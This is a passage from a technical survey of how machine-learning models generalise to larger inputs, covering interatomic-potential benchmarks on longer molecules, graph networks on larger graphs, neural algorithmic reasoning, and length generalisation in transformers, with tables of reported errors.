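In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark named GMD. One of its five tasks changes little besides the length of the molecule. Models train on straight-chain alkanes with two to six carbons (ethane to hexane) and are tested on those with seven to 13. An alkane contains only carbon and hydrogen, joined by single bonds, and each additional carbon inserts one more CH₂ group into the chain.

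Nourollah and colleagues used a fast learned simulator to produce a trajectory for each molecule at 300 kelvin and kept about 2,000 snapshots from it. They computed the energy and forces of every snapshot with the same DFT settings. They trained on 1,000 snapshots per molecule and used 200 other snapshots of the same molecules as the in-distribution test. This test is nearly a same-size control, because the short and long chains were prepared in the same way. But it contains only new shapes of molecules seen in training, whereas the long chains are molecules the model has never seen. Leaving butane out of training and testing on it would show how much it matters that a molecule is new.

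Nourollah and colleagues plot the error at each chain length. The table gives the average error over the training lengths and over the seven longer ones. The last two rows are foundation models fine-tuned on the short alkanes, and the others are networks trained from scratch.

| Network | Force error, 2–6 carbons (meV/Å) | Force error, 7–13 carbons | Total energy error, 2–6 carbons (eV) | Total energy error, 7–13 carbons |
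|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquiFormerV2 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.42 | 408 |
| eSCN | 2.6 | 31 | 0.20 | 151 |
| DimeNet++ | 3.0 | 1,412 | 0.09 | 355 |
| MACE | 3.4 | 6.1 | 0.0016 | 0.0087 |
| GemNet | 3.7 | 13 | 0.29 | 223 |
| PaiNN | 8.8 | 68 | 0.26 | 35 |
| NequIP | 15 | 28 | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| SchNet | 35 | 1,684 | 1.06 | 83 |
| MACE-MP-0 Large, fine-tuned | 5.2 | 8.9 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| UMA Small, fine-tuned | 20 | 19 | 0.042 | 0.11 |

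Many of the networks predict forces well on the longer chains. The force error of MACE, a message-passing network, less than doubles. Its total energy error grows more than fivefold, but the average test chain also grows from 14 atoms to 32, so the error per atom grows by a factor of 2.4. The force errors of DimeNet++ and SchNet are about as large as the forces. DimeNet++ was slightly more accurate than MACE on the short alkanes, so the in-distribution test did not reveal that it would fail on longer ones.

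The cutoff may be part of the reason. Nourollah and colleagues tuned the settings of most networks on the short alkanes, where a long cutoff does no harm. SchNet's tuned cutoff is 11.5 ångströms, and the carbon chain of a stretched hexane is only about 6.4 ångströms long, so in training every atom had the whole molecule within its cutoff. The chain of tridecane, with 13 carbons, is about 15 ångströms long, and atoms near its middle have more neighbours within the cutoff than any atom in training. EquiFormerV2 has a similar cutoff, 11.1 ångströms, but uses at most 16 neighbours per atom, and atoms in hexane already have that many. DimeNet++ has a cutoff of only 6.1 ångströms, though five rounds of message passing extend its reach to about 30 ångströms. Retraining one network with several cutoffs would test this explanation.

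EquiFormerV2 has the most accurate forces on the long chains but the worst energies, wrong by 408 electronvolts on average. This is possible because a constant error in a molecule's energy does not affect the forces. Each additional CH₂ group changes the total energy by more than 1,000 electronvolts, so a small fault in how a model accounts for added atoms produces a large error. The six networks with energy errors above 30 electronvolts all came from one software package, fairchem, while MACE and NequIP came from others. For the foundation models, Nourollah and colleagues also re-estimated the reference energy of each element before fine-tuning. The large energy errors may therefore have more to do with how these reference energies were handled than with the networks' architecture.

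A variant of the task supports the view that most of these failures come from chain lengths missing from the training set. Its training set contains alcohols with two, three and nine to 15 carbons, and carboxylic acids with four to eight. The test set swaps the two families, so every chain length in it also occurs in training, but with the other group at the end of the chain. By the definitions used here, this is interpolation in size. Most networks, including DimeNet++, have test errors close to their errors on the types of molecule they were trained on, and only SchNet still fails.

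### New groups on chains of familiar length

The other four GMD tasks use the same chain lengths as the training set but change the attached chemical groups. An alcohol has an OH group, and an aldehyde has an oxygen double-bonded to the last carbon. A carboxylic acid has both on the same carbon, and an amine has an NH₂ group.

| Task | Training molecules | Test molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Alcohols, aldehydes and molecules with several of either group | Carboxylic acids |
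| Duplication | Acids with one acid group | Acids with two |
| Combination | Molecules with two amine groups or two acid groups | Amino acids, with one of each |
| Fission | Acids with one acid group | Alcohols and aldehydes |

The test molecules are at most slightly larger than the training molecules. Pentanoic acid, which has one acid group, and pentanedioic acid, which has two, both have 17 atoms. In the fission task, the test molecules have fewer heavy atoms than the training molecules with the same chain. The next table shows force errors in meV/Å, with the in-distribution error first.

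| Task | MACE | EquiFormerV2 | MACE-MP-0 Large, fine-tuned | UMA Small, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer alkanes | 3.4 → 6.1 | 1.5 → 4.0 | 5.2 → 8.9 | 20 → 19 |
| Fusion | 4.7 → 89 | 8.2 → 139 | 9.8 → 65 | 15 → 66 |
| Duplication | 4.9 → 39 | 7.9 → 54 | 8.4 → 32 | 99 → 116 |
| Combination | 5.3 → 13 | 6.6 → 16 | 10 → 20 | 22 → 22 |
| Fission | 4.9 → 189 | 7.9 → 82 | 8.4 → 75 | 99 → 118 |

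MACE's error rises 19-fold for fusion and 38-fold for fission, compared with 1.8-fold for chains of up to twice the length. Combination has the smallest effect of the four. An unfamiliar arrangement of a few atoms increases these networks' error far more than adding seven carbons does.

Per-atom error maps are consistent with this. In hexanoic acid, a test molecule of the fusion task, all six mapped networks make most of their error on the acid group and remain accurate on the carbon chain. The predicted forces point in roughly the right direction but have the wrong magnitude. Adding amides, which contain a similar fusion of two groups, to the training set did not improve predictions for the acids.

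Nourollah and colleagues chose the training molecules so that a model with the right physical principles should be able to generalise, but it is debatable whether these data alone are enough. When an OH group and a double-bonded oxygen share a carbon, they affect each other, and the fusion training set contains little information about that effect. Nourollah and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with fission, where part of the change is new local chemistry.

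The errors from duplicating an acid group are more surprising, because each group looks much like the one in training. In octanedioic acid, errors are still higher for both groups, although a chain of eight carbons holds them about 9 ångströms apart. The networks' reach extends well beyond a group's close surroundings, so a distant second group changes their predictions even when those surroundings are familiar.

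The energy errors for duplication have a simpler cause, at least in part. All training molecules in this task have the formula CₙH₂ₙO₂, so a network fits the training data equally well whether it assigns the energy of the two oxygens to those atoms or to a fixed constant. The test molecules have four oxygens, so the two choices give different predictions. The same difficulty arises in counting edges in graphs with a constant ratio of nodes to edges. SchNet, PaiNN and eSCN are wrong by 3,929 to 3,963 electronvolts, which is close to the total energy of two oxygen atoms. In the fission task, the same trained networks are tested on molecules with one fewer oxygen than in training, rather than two more, and their errors are about half as large, from 1,936 to 1,972 electronvolts.

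The combination task avoids this problem. An amino acid's atom counts are the average of those in the corresponding diamine and diacid, so any rule that adds up a fixed energy for each type of atom and is right for the diamine and diacid will also be right for the amino acid. MACE's energy error rises only from 0.003 to 0.008 electronvolts on this task, compared with 0.003 to 2.6 electronvolts on duplication.

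### Foundation models and the molecules they may already know

Pretraining on millions of structures did not give a consistent advantage. The fine-tuned MACE-MP-0 Large had lower force errors than MACE trained from scratch on the test molecules for fusion, duplication and fission, but higher errors for longer alkanes and combination. Fine-tuning took about ten days per task on four data-centre processors, while training MACE from scratch took two days on a single workstation card. Nourollah and colleagues report the spread between test samples but not between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

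Without fine-tuning, the medium-sized MACE-MP-0 shows no gap in the fusion task. Its force error is 162 meV/Å on the training molecules and 139 meV/Å on the acids. Nourollah and colleagues think this is because broad pretraining data usually covers small organic molecules such as decanol and decanoic acid, so neither is really new to the model, as "unseen" in GMD only means absent from the fine-tuning set.

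This explanation is plausible for UMA, whose pretraining data include OMol25, with systems of up to 350 atoms; tridecane has 41. It is less convincing for MACE-MP-0, which learned mainly from inorganic crystals. A model that is equally inaccurate on both groups would also show no gap, and errors of about 150 meV/Å are high. Differences in DFT settings account for only about 27 meV/Å of that. Nourollah and colleagues did not search the pretraining data for the test molecules, so the overlap is a conjecture. Anyone testing such a model on larger inputs needs to report which sizes its pretraining covered.

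Longer fine-tuning also makes the gap between short and long chains look worse, even though it reduces the error on both. For the small MACE-MP-0 on alkanes, increasing fine-tuning from 25 to 2,000 passes over the data reduced the force error from 63 to 9.3 meV/Å on short chains and from 81 to 14.8 meV/Å on long ones. The ratio of long-chain to short-chain error rose from 1.3 to 1.6 because the short-chain error fell by a larger proportion.

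### How long the training chain has to be

Hexane, the longest training alkane in GMD, turns out to be a favourable choice. Hooven, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Organic and Polymeric Systems*, trained a separate MACE potential on each of the eight alkanes from methane to octane and tested every potential on every alkane. They simulated liquids of 64 molecules and computed the labels with a faster approximation to DFT. They wanted to find out how small a molecule can stand in for a polymer, a chain too long for routine quantum calculations.

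Force errors on other alkanes fall from 20–30 meV/Å to 3–6 meV/Å when the potential is trained on butane instead of a shorter alkane, but training on alkanes longer than hexane reduces them little further. Butane is the shortest alkane whose carbon chain can twist about a central bond, so potentials trained on shorter ones have no examples of that motion. To explain why the improvement levels off after hexane, Hooven and colleagues compared the surroundings of CH₂ groups in the different liquids. These surroundings become more alike as the chains grow, so the extra inner groups in heptane and octane add little to what is already in liquid hexane.

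The same thresholds appear on longer chains. For decane and dodecane, which have 10 and 12 carbons, the error drops from about 30 meV/Å when the potential is trained on propane to 5–6 when it is trained on butane, and to 1.5–2 with hexane, heptane or octane. Errors on branched and ring-shaped alkanes are higher, typically levelling off at 6–10 meV/Å. A potential trained on octane is therefore less accurate on cyclohexane, a smaller molecule whose atoms have unfamiliar surroundings, than on the longer straight chains.

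Energy predictions again transfer less well than force predictions. Each potential was trained on molecules of a single composition, so its training data cannot determine how much energy to assign to carbon and how much to hydrogen. The resulting error is nearly constant for each pair of training and test alkanes. For potentials trained on butane or longer chains, the error is proportional to the difference in carbon content between the two alkanes, with a correlation of 0.9997. A linear correction removes much of the error, but fitting it requires labels for more than one chain length.

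In a polymer, the weak forces between neighbouring chains also matter, and the much larger energies within each chain can hide a model's errors in predicting them. Hooven and colleagues fitted a simpler model to the energy between molecules. With a standard description of each atom's surroundings, it reached the usual target of 1 meV per atom in only three cases when tested on another alkane. Subtracting the contribution of each molecule alone from the description greatly increased that number. Dodecane is far shorter than the chains in any commercial plastic, and the experiment did not include tangled or charged chains.

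### Separating size from a change of chemistry

Alkanes are an easy case because their electrons stay close to the bonds. Friederich trained his networks on molecules with at most ten heavy atoms and tested them on ordinary larger molecules as well as on conjugated ones. These are the errors in the three lowest excitation energies, in electronvolts:

| Test molecules | LEH-MACE | Softened minimum | X-MACE |
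|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 heavy atoms | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 11–20 heavy atoms | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Conjugated dyes | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Ladder-shaped conjugated molecules, up to 30 heavy atoms | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

LEH-MACE's error is no higher on molecules of up to twice the size than on small ones, but it doubles on the conjugated ladders. X-MACE derives all excitations from one sum over the atoms, and for larger molecules this sum falls outside its training range. Adding other dyes to the training set reduced LEH-MACE's error on held-out dyes from 0.29 to 0.17 electronvolts. The error on dyes was therefore largely due to missing examples, though the added dyes brought both conjugation and larger sizes into the training set.

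Friederich also ran a size split on a public dataset, QCDGE, with a control that most such tests lack. LEH-MACE, trained on molecules with up to eight heavy atoms, had an error of 0.115 electronvolts at nine heavy atoms and 0.256 at ten. The molecules with up to nine heavy atoms derive from QM9, while those with ten come from GDB-11. To separate the effect of size from that of the change in source, Friederich trained the same network on the same number of molecules, chosen at random, 83% of which had nine heavy atoms. Its error at ten was still 0.233. Most of the jump therefore comes from the different chemistry of the molecules with ten heavy atoms, and only about 0.02 electronvolts from leaving the larger molecules out of training. QMALL had no such control for its own jump in energy error between nine and ten heavy atoms.

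### Billion-atom simulations and large nanoparticles

A local potential can run on systems of almost any size, and readers can easily mistake reports of very large simulations for evidence of accuracy. In *Overcoming speed-accuracy trade-offs with medium-sized interatomic potentials*, Walsh, Bertin and colleagues (2026) built a potential for helium-containing alloys of six metals. They generated training structures by distorting crystal cells that repeat in all directions and contain at most ten atoms for pure elements and five for alloys.

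They then compared the potential with DFT on missing atoms, extra atoms squeezed into the crystal, surfaces, and boundaries between crystal grains, none of which were in the training set. The predictions agreed well with DFT, which is evidence that a potential can learn about larger structures from small cells. Walsh and colleagues also found that adding parameters kept reducing the error on unused frames from the training trajectories, while the error on different structures levelled off. The test on unused frames resembles GMD's in-distribution test and would have favoured needlessly large models.

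Finally, they simulated radiation damage in systems of a billion atoms for 40 picoseconds. They present this as a demonstration, without a reference calculation. The simulation shows that the program is fast and stable enough to run at that size, but not whether the forces are right in the hot, partly melted regions. Someone could check those forces by cutting out small pieces of these regions and computing them with DFT.

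A benchmark can hold out larger systems and still show little about the effect of size. *How Far Can You Grow?* (Polat, Serpedin and colleagues, 2026) presents RADII, which tests models that generate the positions of atoms in spherical nanoparticles of ten materials. Training covers radii from 8 to 28 ångströms. The extrapolation test includes larger particles, with radii of 29 and 30 ångströms and at most 24% more atoms than in training, and smaller ones, with radii of 6 and 7 ångströms. The headline figure averages all four radii. For the three models that Polat and colleagues call well-behaved, the typical error in position is about 13% higher than on held-out radii within the training range.

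The larger radii account for that increase, so it is not a sign of failed extrapolation. The extrapolation radii average 18 ångströms, 12.5% more than the average of 16 within the training range, and the error grows in proportion to the radius even within that range. A program that placed every atom at the centre of the particle would show the same increase. Its error would be about 0.77 times the radius, or 12.4 ångströms on average within the training range. The three models have errors of 7.2, 11.6 and 17.5 ångströms there, so one does worse than this program and another barely better. A larger version of a fourth model, MatterGen, is equally inaccurate inside and outside the training range, with an error of about 1.1 times the radius at radii of 11, 21 and 30 ångströms.

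## Experiments on synthetic graphs and algorithms

Lengthening a molecule usually changes its chemistry too, and labels for large molecules are hard to obtain. Synthetic graphs avoid both problems. A program can double the number of nodes while keeping the number of neighbours per node about the same, or change the number of neighbours while keeping the number of nodes fixed. For many tasks, an ordinary algorithm can compute the correct answer at any size. In these experiments, networks often fail on larger graphs because the local structure changes along with the size. Tasks that need more steps on larger graphs pose a separate problem, which recent work has partly solved.

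### Why a larger random graph can also be a denser one

The simplest random graph, named after Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, has two settings: the number of nodes *n* and the edge probability *p*. A program goes through all pairs of nodes and links each pair with probability *p*. Every node has *n* − 1 possible neighbours, so its average degree is

$$\bar d = p\,(n-1)$$

With *p* = 0.3, a node has 14.7 neighbours on average in a graph of 50 nodes and 29.7 in a graph of 100. To keep the average at 14.7 in the larger graph, *p* must fall to about 0.148.

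| Nodes | Edge probability | Average degree | Expected triangles | Chance that two neighbours of a node share an edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3 | 14.7 | 529 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 29.7 | 4,366 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.148 | 14.7 | 529 | 15% |

At a fixed edge probability, the node degrees in the two graphs hardly overlap. About three-quarters of the nodes have 11 to 18 neighbours in the smaller graph and 25 to 34 in the larger one. A network that sums over neighbours therefore computes sums about twice as large as in training at nearly every node.

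If the degree is kept fixed as the graph grows, a node's neighbours share fewer edges with each other and so form fewer triangles with it. Every way of enlarging this kind of graph changes some property besides its size. But an ordinary message-passing network cannot detect triangles when all nodes start with the same features, so a fixed degree is the better control for such a network.

### Varying size and local structure separately

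Yehudai and colleagues used random graphs to test whether training produces the kind of faulty network that their theorem allows. A "teacher" network with fixed random weights labels every graph, and a "student" network of the same design, but twice as wide, learns to reproduce the labels. They chose this task because the teacher's weights solve it perfectly at any size, so a failure cannot mean that the student is unable to express the rule.

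In the main experiments, the students trained on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes with *p* = 0.3. Their error on new graphs of the same kind was practically zero. Yehudai and colleagues then made four comparisons, averaging over ten training runs:

- **Larger graphs with the same edge probability.** The error grows with the number of nodes, and the problem persists up to 500 nodes.
- **Larger graphs with the same average degree.** The error stays much lower.
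- **Graphs of 100 nodes with edge probabilities from 0.05 to 0.5.** The error is lowest at *p* = 0.15, where the degree matches the training graphs.
- **A wider range of training sizes.** The error at 150 nodes falls as the largest training graphs approach that size.

The comparison at 100 nodes is the most informative because only the degree varies. Graphs with too few neighbours per node also raise the error, so the larger sums produced by extra neighbours are not the only cause. Students with more layers did worse on larger graphs. This fits the theory, since deeper networks respond to larger local patterns, which are more often absent from the training graphs.

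The difference in local structure is a much weaker predictor of the loss of accuracy in real data. Yehudai and colleagues trained a network on the smallest half of the graphs in each of seven collections and tested it on the largest tenth. Each task has two classes.

| Collection | Difference in local patterns (0 to 1) | Accuracy on small graphs (%) | Accuracy on large graphs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
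| Deezer (social) | 1.00 | 56.5 | 41.1 |
| Twitch (social) | 1.00 | 69.7 | 60.5 |
| IMDB (social) | 0.99 | 63.2 | 55.9 |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| NCI1 (compounds) | 0.16 | 75.5 | 65.9 |
| NCI109 (compounds) | 0.16 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| D&D (proteins) | 0.15 | 71.1 | 76.3 |

The network loses about as much accuracy on the two collections of chemical compounds as on Twitch, although the compounds' local patterns differ far less between small and large graphs. On D&D, local patterns differ almost as much as in the compounds, but accuracy rises by five points. On Deezer, the network does worse than random guessing, which suggests that the balance of the classes, or the link between structure and class, also changes with size. A generated task with a fixed teacher rules out a change in that link.

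### Labelling nodes and counting triangles

Some graph tasks require a label for each node, and others require one answer about the whole graph. In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) compared one task of each kind. Their generator builds graphs from communities, which are groups of nodes with typical features and typical rates of linking to each other. The same communities recur in many graphs, while the number of nodes, the average degree and the preference for links within a community can each be set separately. They trained nine networks on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of 250 to 400 and 550 to 700 nodes.

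In the first task, the network has to identify each node's community. Accuracy fell by only about 2% on the larger graphs for most networks. A node's features and those of its neighbours largely determine its community, and these features are similar in large and small graphs. The drop was slightly larger for GPS, a transformer for graphs, and for neural sheaf diffusion. Van Langendonck and colleagues attribute this to the parts of these two networks that use information from the whole graph.

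The second task is to count the triangles in the graph. Only GPS, neural sheaf diffusion and GIN, a standard message-passing network, could count them well at the training sizes. On larger graphs GIN failed and the other two kept their accuracy, although neural sheaf diffusion ran out of memory on the largest. Van Langendonck and colleagues conclude that traditional message-passing networks overfit to the training sizes, but their evidence concerns one design, because GIN was the only network of that type that had learned the task.

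Triangle counts in random graphs suggest a reason for GIN's failure. When the number of nodes doubles at a fixed average degree, the expected number of triangles stays at 529, but a network that adds up a typical contribution from each node would predict about 1,058. The exact numbers differ for the GraphUniverse graphs because they have communities, but the count should grow just as little if the average degree and the communities stay the same.

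Van Langendonck and colleagues divide the error in counting triangles by the average number of nodes, which makes successes on larger graphs harder to judge. The average is about 125 nodes in training and 625 in the largest test. If a network's score is the same on both, its count is off by five times as many triangles in the larger graphs, although the true count may hardly have changed.

### Shortest paths on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes

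A higher degree need not cause errors if the network combines neighbours suitably. The Bellman–Ford algorithm takes the minimum over a node's neighbours, which does not grow with their number. Wittig and colleagues trained a two-layer network with this structure to perform two steps of the algorithm. According to their theorem, three small path graphs are enough training data. To make training easier, they added copies with edges half and twice as long, and a graph with several routes to the farthest node.

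The network was tested on three families of much larger graphs. The error at each node is the difference between the predicted and true distances, divided by the true distance plus one.

| Test graphs | Average degree at 64 nodes | Average degree at 1,024 nodes | Error at 64 nodes | Error at 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed degree | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.0035 | 0.0030 |
| Random, edge probability 0.1 | 6.3 | 102.3 | 0.0034 | 0.0038 |
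| Mixed, including stars and complete graphs | varies | varies | 0.0032 | 0.0033 |

The first two families are the same at 64 nodes. At 1,024 nodes their degrees differ by a factor of 16, yet both errors remain below 0.4%. Yehudai and colleagues' student networks, which used sums, failed when the degree changed much less.

The choice of penalty on the weights affected the network's precision more than its ability to handle larger graphs. On the mixed graphs with 1,024 nodes, the error was 0.0033 with the weighted penalty from the theorem, 0.0056 with the plain sum of absolute weights, and 0.037 with the sum of squares, though this last figure varied widely between three training runs. The error was not clearly higher at 1,024 nodes than at 64 with any of the penalties. Wittig and colleagues report no network trained without a penalty, so the experiment does not show whether a penalty is necessary.

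Leaving out information or layers increased the error far more. Without a mark on the source node, the error was 0.84 on mixed graphs of 64 nodes, and the network could not even fit its training graphs. A two-layer network trained to predict three steps had an error of 1.54 at 64 nodes and 0.57 at 1,024. The error fell on the larger random graphs probably because they are so dense that two steps already reach almost every node and the third changes little.

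Running the trained two-step network twice in a row gave four steps of Bellman–Ford with an error of 0.004 on mixed graphs of 64 nodes. This is encouraging for tasks where a larger graph needs more steps. The tests at 1,024 nodes did not cover such tasks.

### Algorithms that take longer on larger inputs

Most algorithms take more steps on larger inputs. Insertion sort, which orders numbers by inserting them one at a time into a sorted list, can need up to 120 comparisons for 16 numbers and 2,016 for 64. Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train networks to carry out algorithms step by step. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) explains that if a network has learned a step that doesn't depend on input size, it can repeat that step more times on a larger input.

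The standard benchmark, CLRS, dates from 2022. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) describes it as 30 tasks from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, with test examples much larger than the training examples. CLRS includes each algorithm's intermediate states, known as hints, as well as the final answers. *FloydNet* (2026) uses the common setup of training at size 16 and testing at size 64, and also tests at sizes up to 256. SALSA-CLRS, a successor with sparser graphs, covers a wider range of sizes.

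Hints do not guarantee that a network learns the right step. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a network that reproduces every hint in training but, on graphs outside the training range, marks nodes as reached before the search has got to them. It also discusses a 2026 study of insertion sort by Mylonas and Spyropoulos, who could often read off the sorted list from the CLRS baseline network well before the real algorithm would have finished. This is a sign that the network had found a shortcut, which may fail on lists of 64 numbers even if it works on lists of 16.

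The SALSA-CLRS baselines also run for exactly as many steps as the true algorithm takes on each test graph, so their scores don't show whether a network could stop at the right time without being given the number of steps.

Several newer methods are designed to make the learned step more reliable. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2025) train each step from the correct discrete state, so the network cannot spread a shortcut over several steps. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* instead improves how the network represents its input, and reports gains on a wide range of the CLRS tasks.

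### Running more steps on larger graphs

*Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* tests directly whether a network benefits from more steps as graphs grow. The test graphs consist of random points with links between close neighbours, at a constant average degree, so the route from one side to the other gets longer as points are added. The correct answer for each node comes from repeated averaging:

$$h^{(t+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde A\,h^{(t)} + \alpha\,b$$

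Here *Ã* takes a weighted combination of the neighbours' values, *b* depends on the node's own input, and *α* sets the balance between them. All tasks need five rounds at 200 nodes. One task needs five rounds at every size. In the others, the number of rounds rises at different rates, reaching 50 at 20,000 nodes in the fastest-growing task.

The networks were trained on graphs of 100 to 200 nodes and tested on graphs of 1,000 to 20,000. When training compared every intermediate result with the final answer, the best number of steps on larger graphs stayed near the number used in training, and further steps made the predictions worse. When training compared each step with the correct partial result, the best number of steps grew with graph size and closely followed the true number.

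The fastest-growing task was an exception, since its best number of steps levelled off at about 2.5 times the training depth. This may not be a serious failure. Suppose each learned step adds an error of at most *ε*, and the correct update shrinks any existing error by a factor *ρ*. Starting from a correct state, the error after *K* steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^{K}}{1-\rho}$$

With *ρ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.01, this is 0.041 after five steps and 0.099 after 50. The correct update also shrinks the influence of earlier steps, so later steps change the answer less and less, and eventually another step adds more error than information.

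The experiment chose the number of steps using labelled validation graphs of each test size. Anyone applying the method would need either a few such graphs or a rule for how the number of steps should grow with graph size. Supervising every step also requires knowing the procedure in advance.

### Travelling salesman and Max-Cut

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places, and no known algorithm for it is both exact and fast. Whether a link belongs in that trip can depend on places far away, so familiar local surroundings aren't enough to decide. Yehudai and colleagues cite several studies from 2017 to 2020 that found size generalisation hard for this problem.

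Max-Cut is the task of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Exact solvers repeatedly split the problem into smaller subproblems, and discard a subproblem when an upper bound shows that it cannot beat the best division found so far. The bound usually comes from a relaxation, an easier problem that replaces each node's choice between two groups with a vector of length one. *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict the solution of this relaxation.

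They also took networks trained on random graphs of 100 nodes and tested them on larger ones. The percentages below show how far the network's bound is from the true optimum of the relaxation, not from the best cut.

| Nodes | Average degree | Gap after training at 100 nodes | Gap after training at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 | – | 0.13% |
| 100 | 9.9 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 150 | 14.9 | 2.5% | – |
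| 200 | 19.9 | 4.1% | – |

The gap is almost seven times as large at 200 nodes as at 100. But the edge probability is always 0.1, so the average degree also doubles, and the experiment can't separate the effect of degree from the effect of size. The problem also gets harder for networks trained and tested on graphs of the same size, whose gap grows almost fivefold from 50 to 100 nodes. If their gap grew by the same factor from 100 to 200 nodes, it would reach about 2.8%, and training on small graphs would account for only about 1.3 percentage points of the 4.1%. This is a guess, which training one network on 200-node graphs would test.

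The solver's answer is correct even when the network predicts poorly, because the solver first shifts the network's output just far enough to guarantee a valid upper bound. A loose bound only makes the solver examine more subproblems. On benchmark graphs of 100 nodes with an edge probability of 0.5, the solver with the network examined 17% more subproblems than the same solver with a standard optimisation program, but took 75 minutes on average instead of more than 11 hours. The largest speed-up was 10.6-fold. The best conventional solvers, which use further techniques, are still often faster.

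This success hardly depends on size generalisation, because the subproblems are smaller than the original graph and the training set included graphs like them. On graphs of 180 nodes with the same edge probability, Chen and colleagues found that results depended on how the network rescaled the vectors between layers. LayerNorm was among the best methods at the training size but failed at 180 nodes, while the alternatives still gave reasonably small gaps. As with several molecular networks, the score at familiar sizes did not predict the failure at larger ones.

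### When small-to-large transfer beats large-to-small

Training on small inputs and testing on large ones is not always the harder direction. Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *Going with the Flow*, studied networks of pipes or cables in which each link has a capacity and belongs to one of *m* agents. Any group of agents *C* can send some maximum flow *v(C)* from a source to a destination through its own links. The Banzhaf value of agent *j* is the extra flow that the agent brings, averaged over all groups of the other agents:

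$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{2^{m-1}} \sum_{C \subseteq A \setminus \{j\}} \big[ v(C \cup \{j\}) - v(C) \big]$$

where *A* is the set of all agents. The sum has 2<sup>*m*−1</sup> terms, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Kempinski and Kachman rescaled the values to add up to 1 and trained three types of graph network to predict them, with 200,000 random graphs for each combination of size, number of agents and edge probability.

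All three types of network did best at the size they were trained on. But networks trained on 20-node graphs and tested on 100-node graphs did much better than those trained on 100 nodes and tested on 20. For molecules, one would expect the opposite, since a large molecule often contains most of the local arrangements found in small ones.

Kempinski and Kachman suggest that small graphs teach basic flow patterns that carry over to larger ones. The variety of the answers offers another explanation. All flow starts at the source, so an agent with no link there usually has less influence. With ten agents and an edge probability of 0.5, each possible link from the source exists and belongs to a given agent with probability 0.05. The chance that an agent has no link at the source is then

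$$0.95^{19} \approx 38\% \text{ with 20 nodes}, \qquad 0.95^{99} \approx 0.6\% \text{ with 100 nodes}$$

In small graphs, influence is therefore likely to be very unequal, while in large ones most agents have a share near one tenth. Training on small graphs would cover both unequal and nearly equal shares, but training on large graphs would cover mainly nearly equal ones. The test on large graphs would also be easier, because always predicting equal shares would give a low error.

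The pattern reverses when the number of agents changes instead of the number of nodes. Networks trained with 20 agents did well with five, but those trained with five did badly with 20. Kempinski and Kachman think that more agents produce a richer set of interactions to learn from. They also warn that their input format may contribute, because it reserves a place for every possible agent and fills unused places with zeros. A network trained with five agents therefore gets no information about what the other 15 places mean.

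## Experiments on longer sequences

Long sequences are often as easy to label as short ones, so researchers can train hundreds of networks on short sequences and test each one at many longer lengths. Accuracy at the longer lengths depends on the random starting weights, how the network represents positions, and how long training lasts, even though these may barely affect accuracy at the training lengths.

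### From SCAN to repeated training runs

SCAN, a dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, includes an early and influential length split. Its inputs are commands such as "jump twice", and the correct output lists the actions, here two jumps. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry information forward in a state of fixed size. The networks made almost no errors when the commands were divided randomly between training and testing. When they were trained on commands that need at most 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 to 48, the best network got only about a fifth right.

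SCAN's length split divides the data by output length. "Jump around left thrice" has only four words but needs 24 actions, so it belongs to the test set. The split therefore mainly tests whether a network can produce longer outputs, and much less whether it can process longer inputs.

A single trained network is also weak evidence of how well a method handles longer inputs. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou and colleagues got transformers to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training, but success varied greatly with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

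In newer designs, accuracy on longer inputs can also vary widely between training runs. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, then tested them on 20 to 60 digits. All runs had similar accuracy at the training lengths, but some stayed accurate on much longer numbers while others collapsed just past 20 digits. On the longer numbers, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 8.7 percentage points with 20 repetitions of the block and 12.2 with one repetition per digit. For ordinary transformers it was below one point, because they all failed. Fixing either the starting weights or the data order did not remove the variation, but randomly varying the number of repetitions during training reduced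 it.

The main score in this experiment is generous because it counts an answer as correct if any number of repetitions from 1 to *n* + 2 produces it, where *n* is the number of digits. At 60 digits, the network has 62 attempts. A lucky guess is practically impossible, since every digit of the sum must be right, but a user would not know which attempt to trust. Kuo and colleagues therefore also report accuracy under a stopping rule that does not use the correct answer.

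### Testing up to eight times the training length

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on a mix of inputs of sizes 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32, with 8,192 examples in total. They then tested the models at those sizes and at 14 larger ones up to 256. For most tasks, size is the number of bits or symbols in the input.

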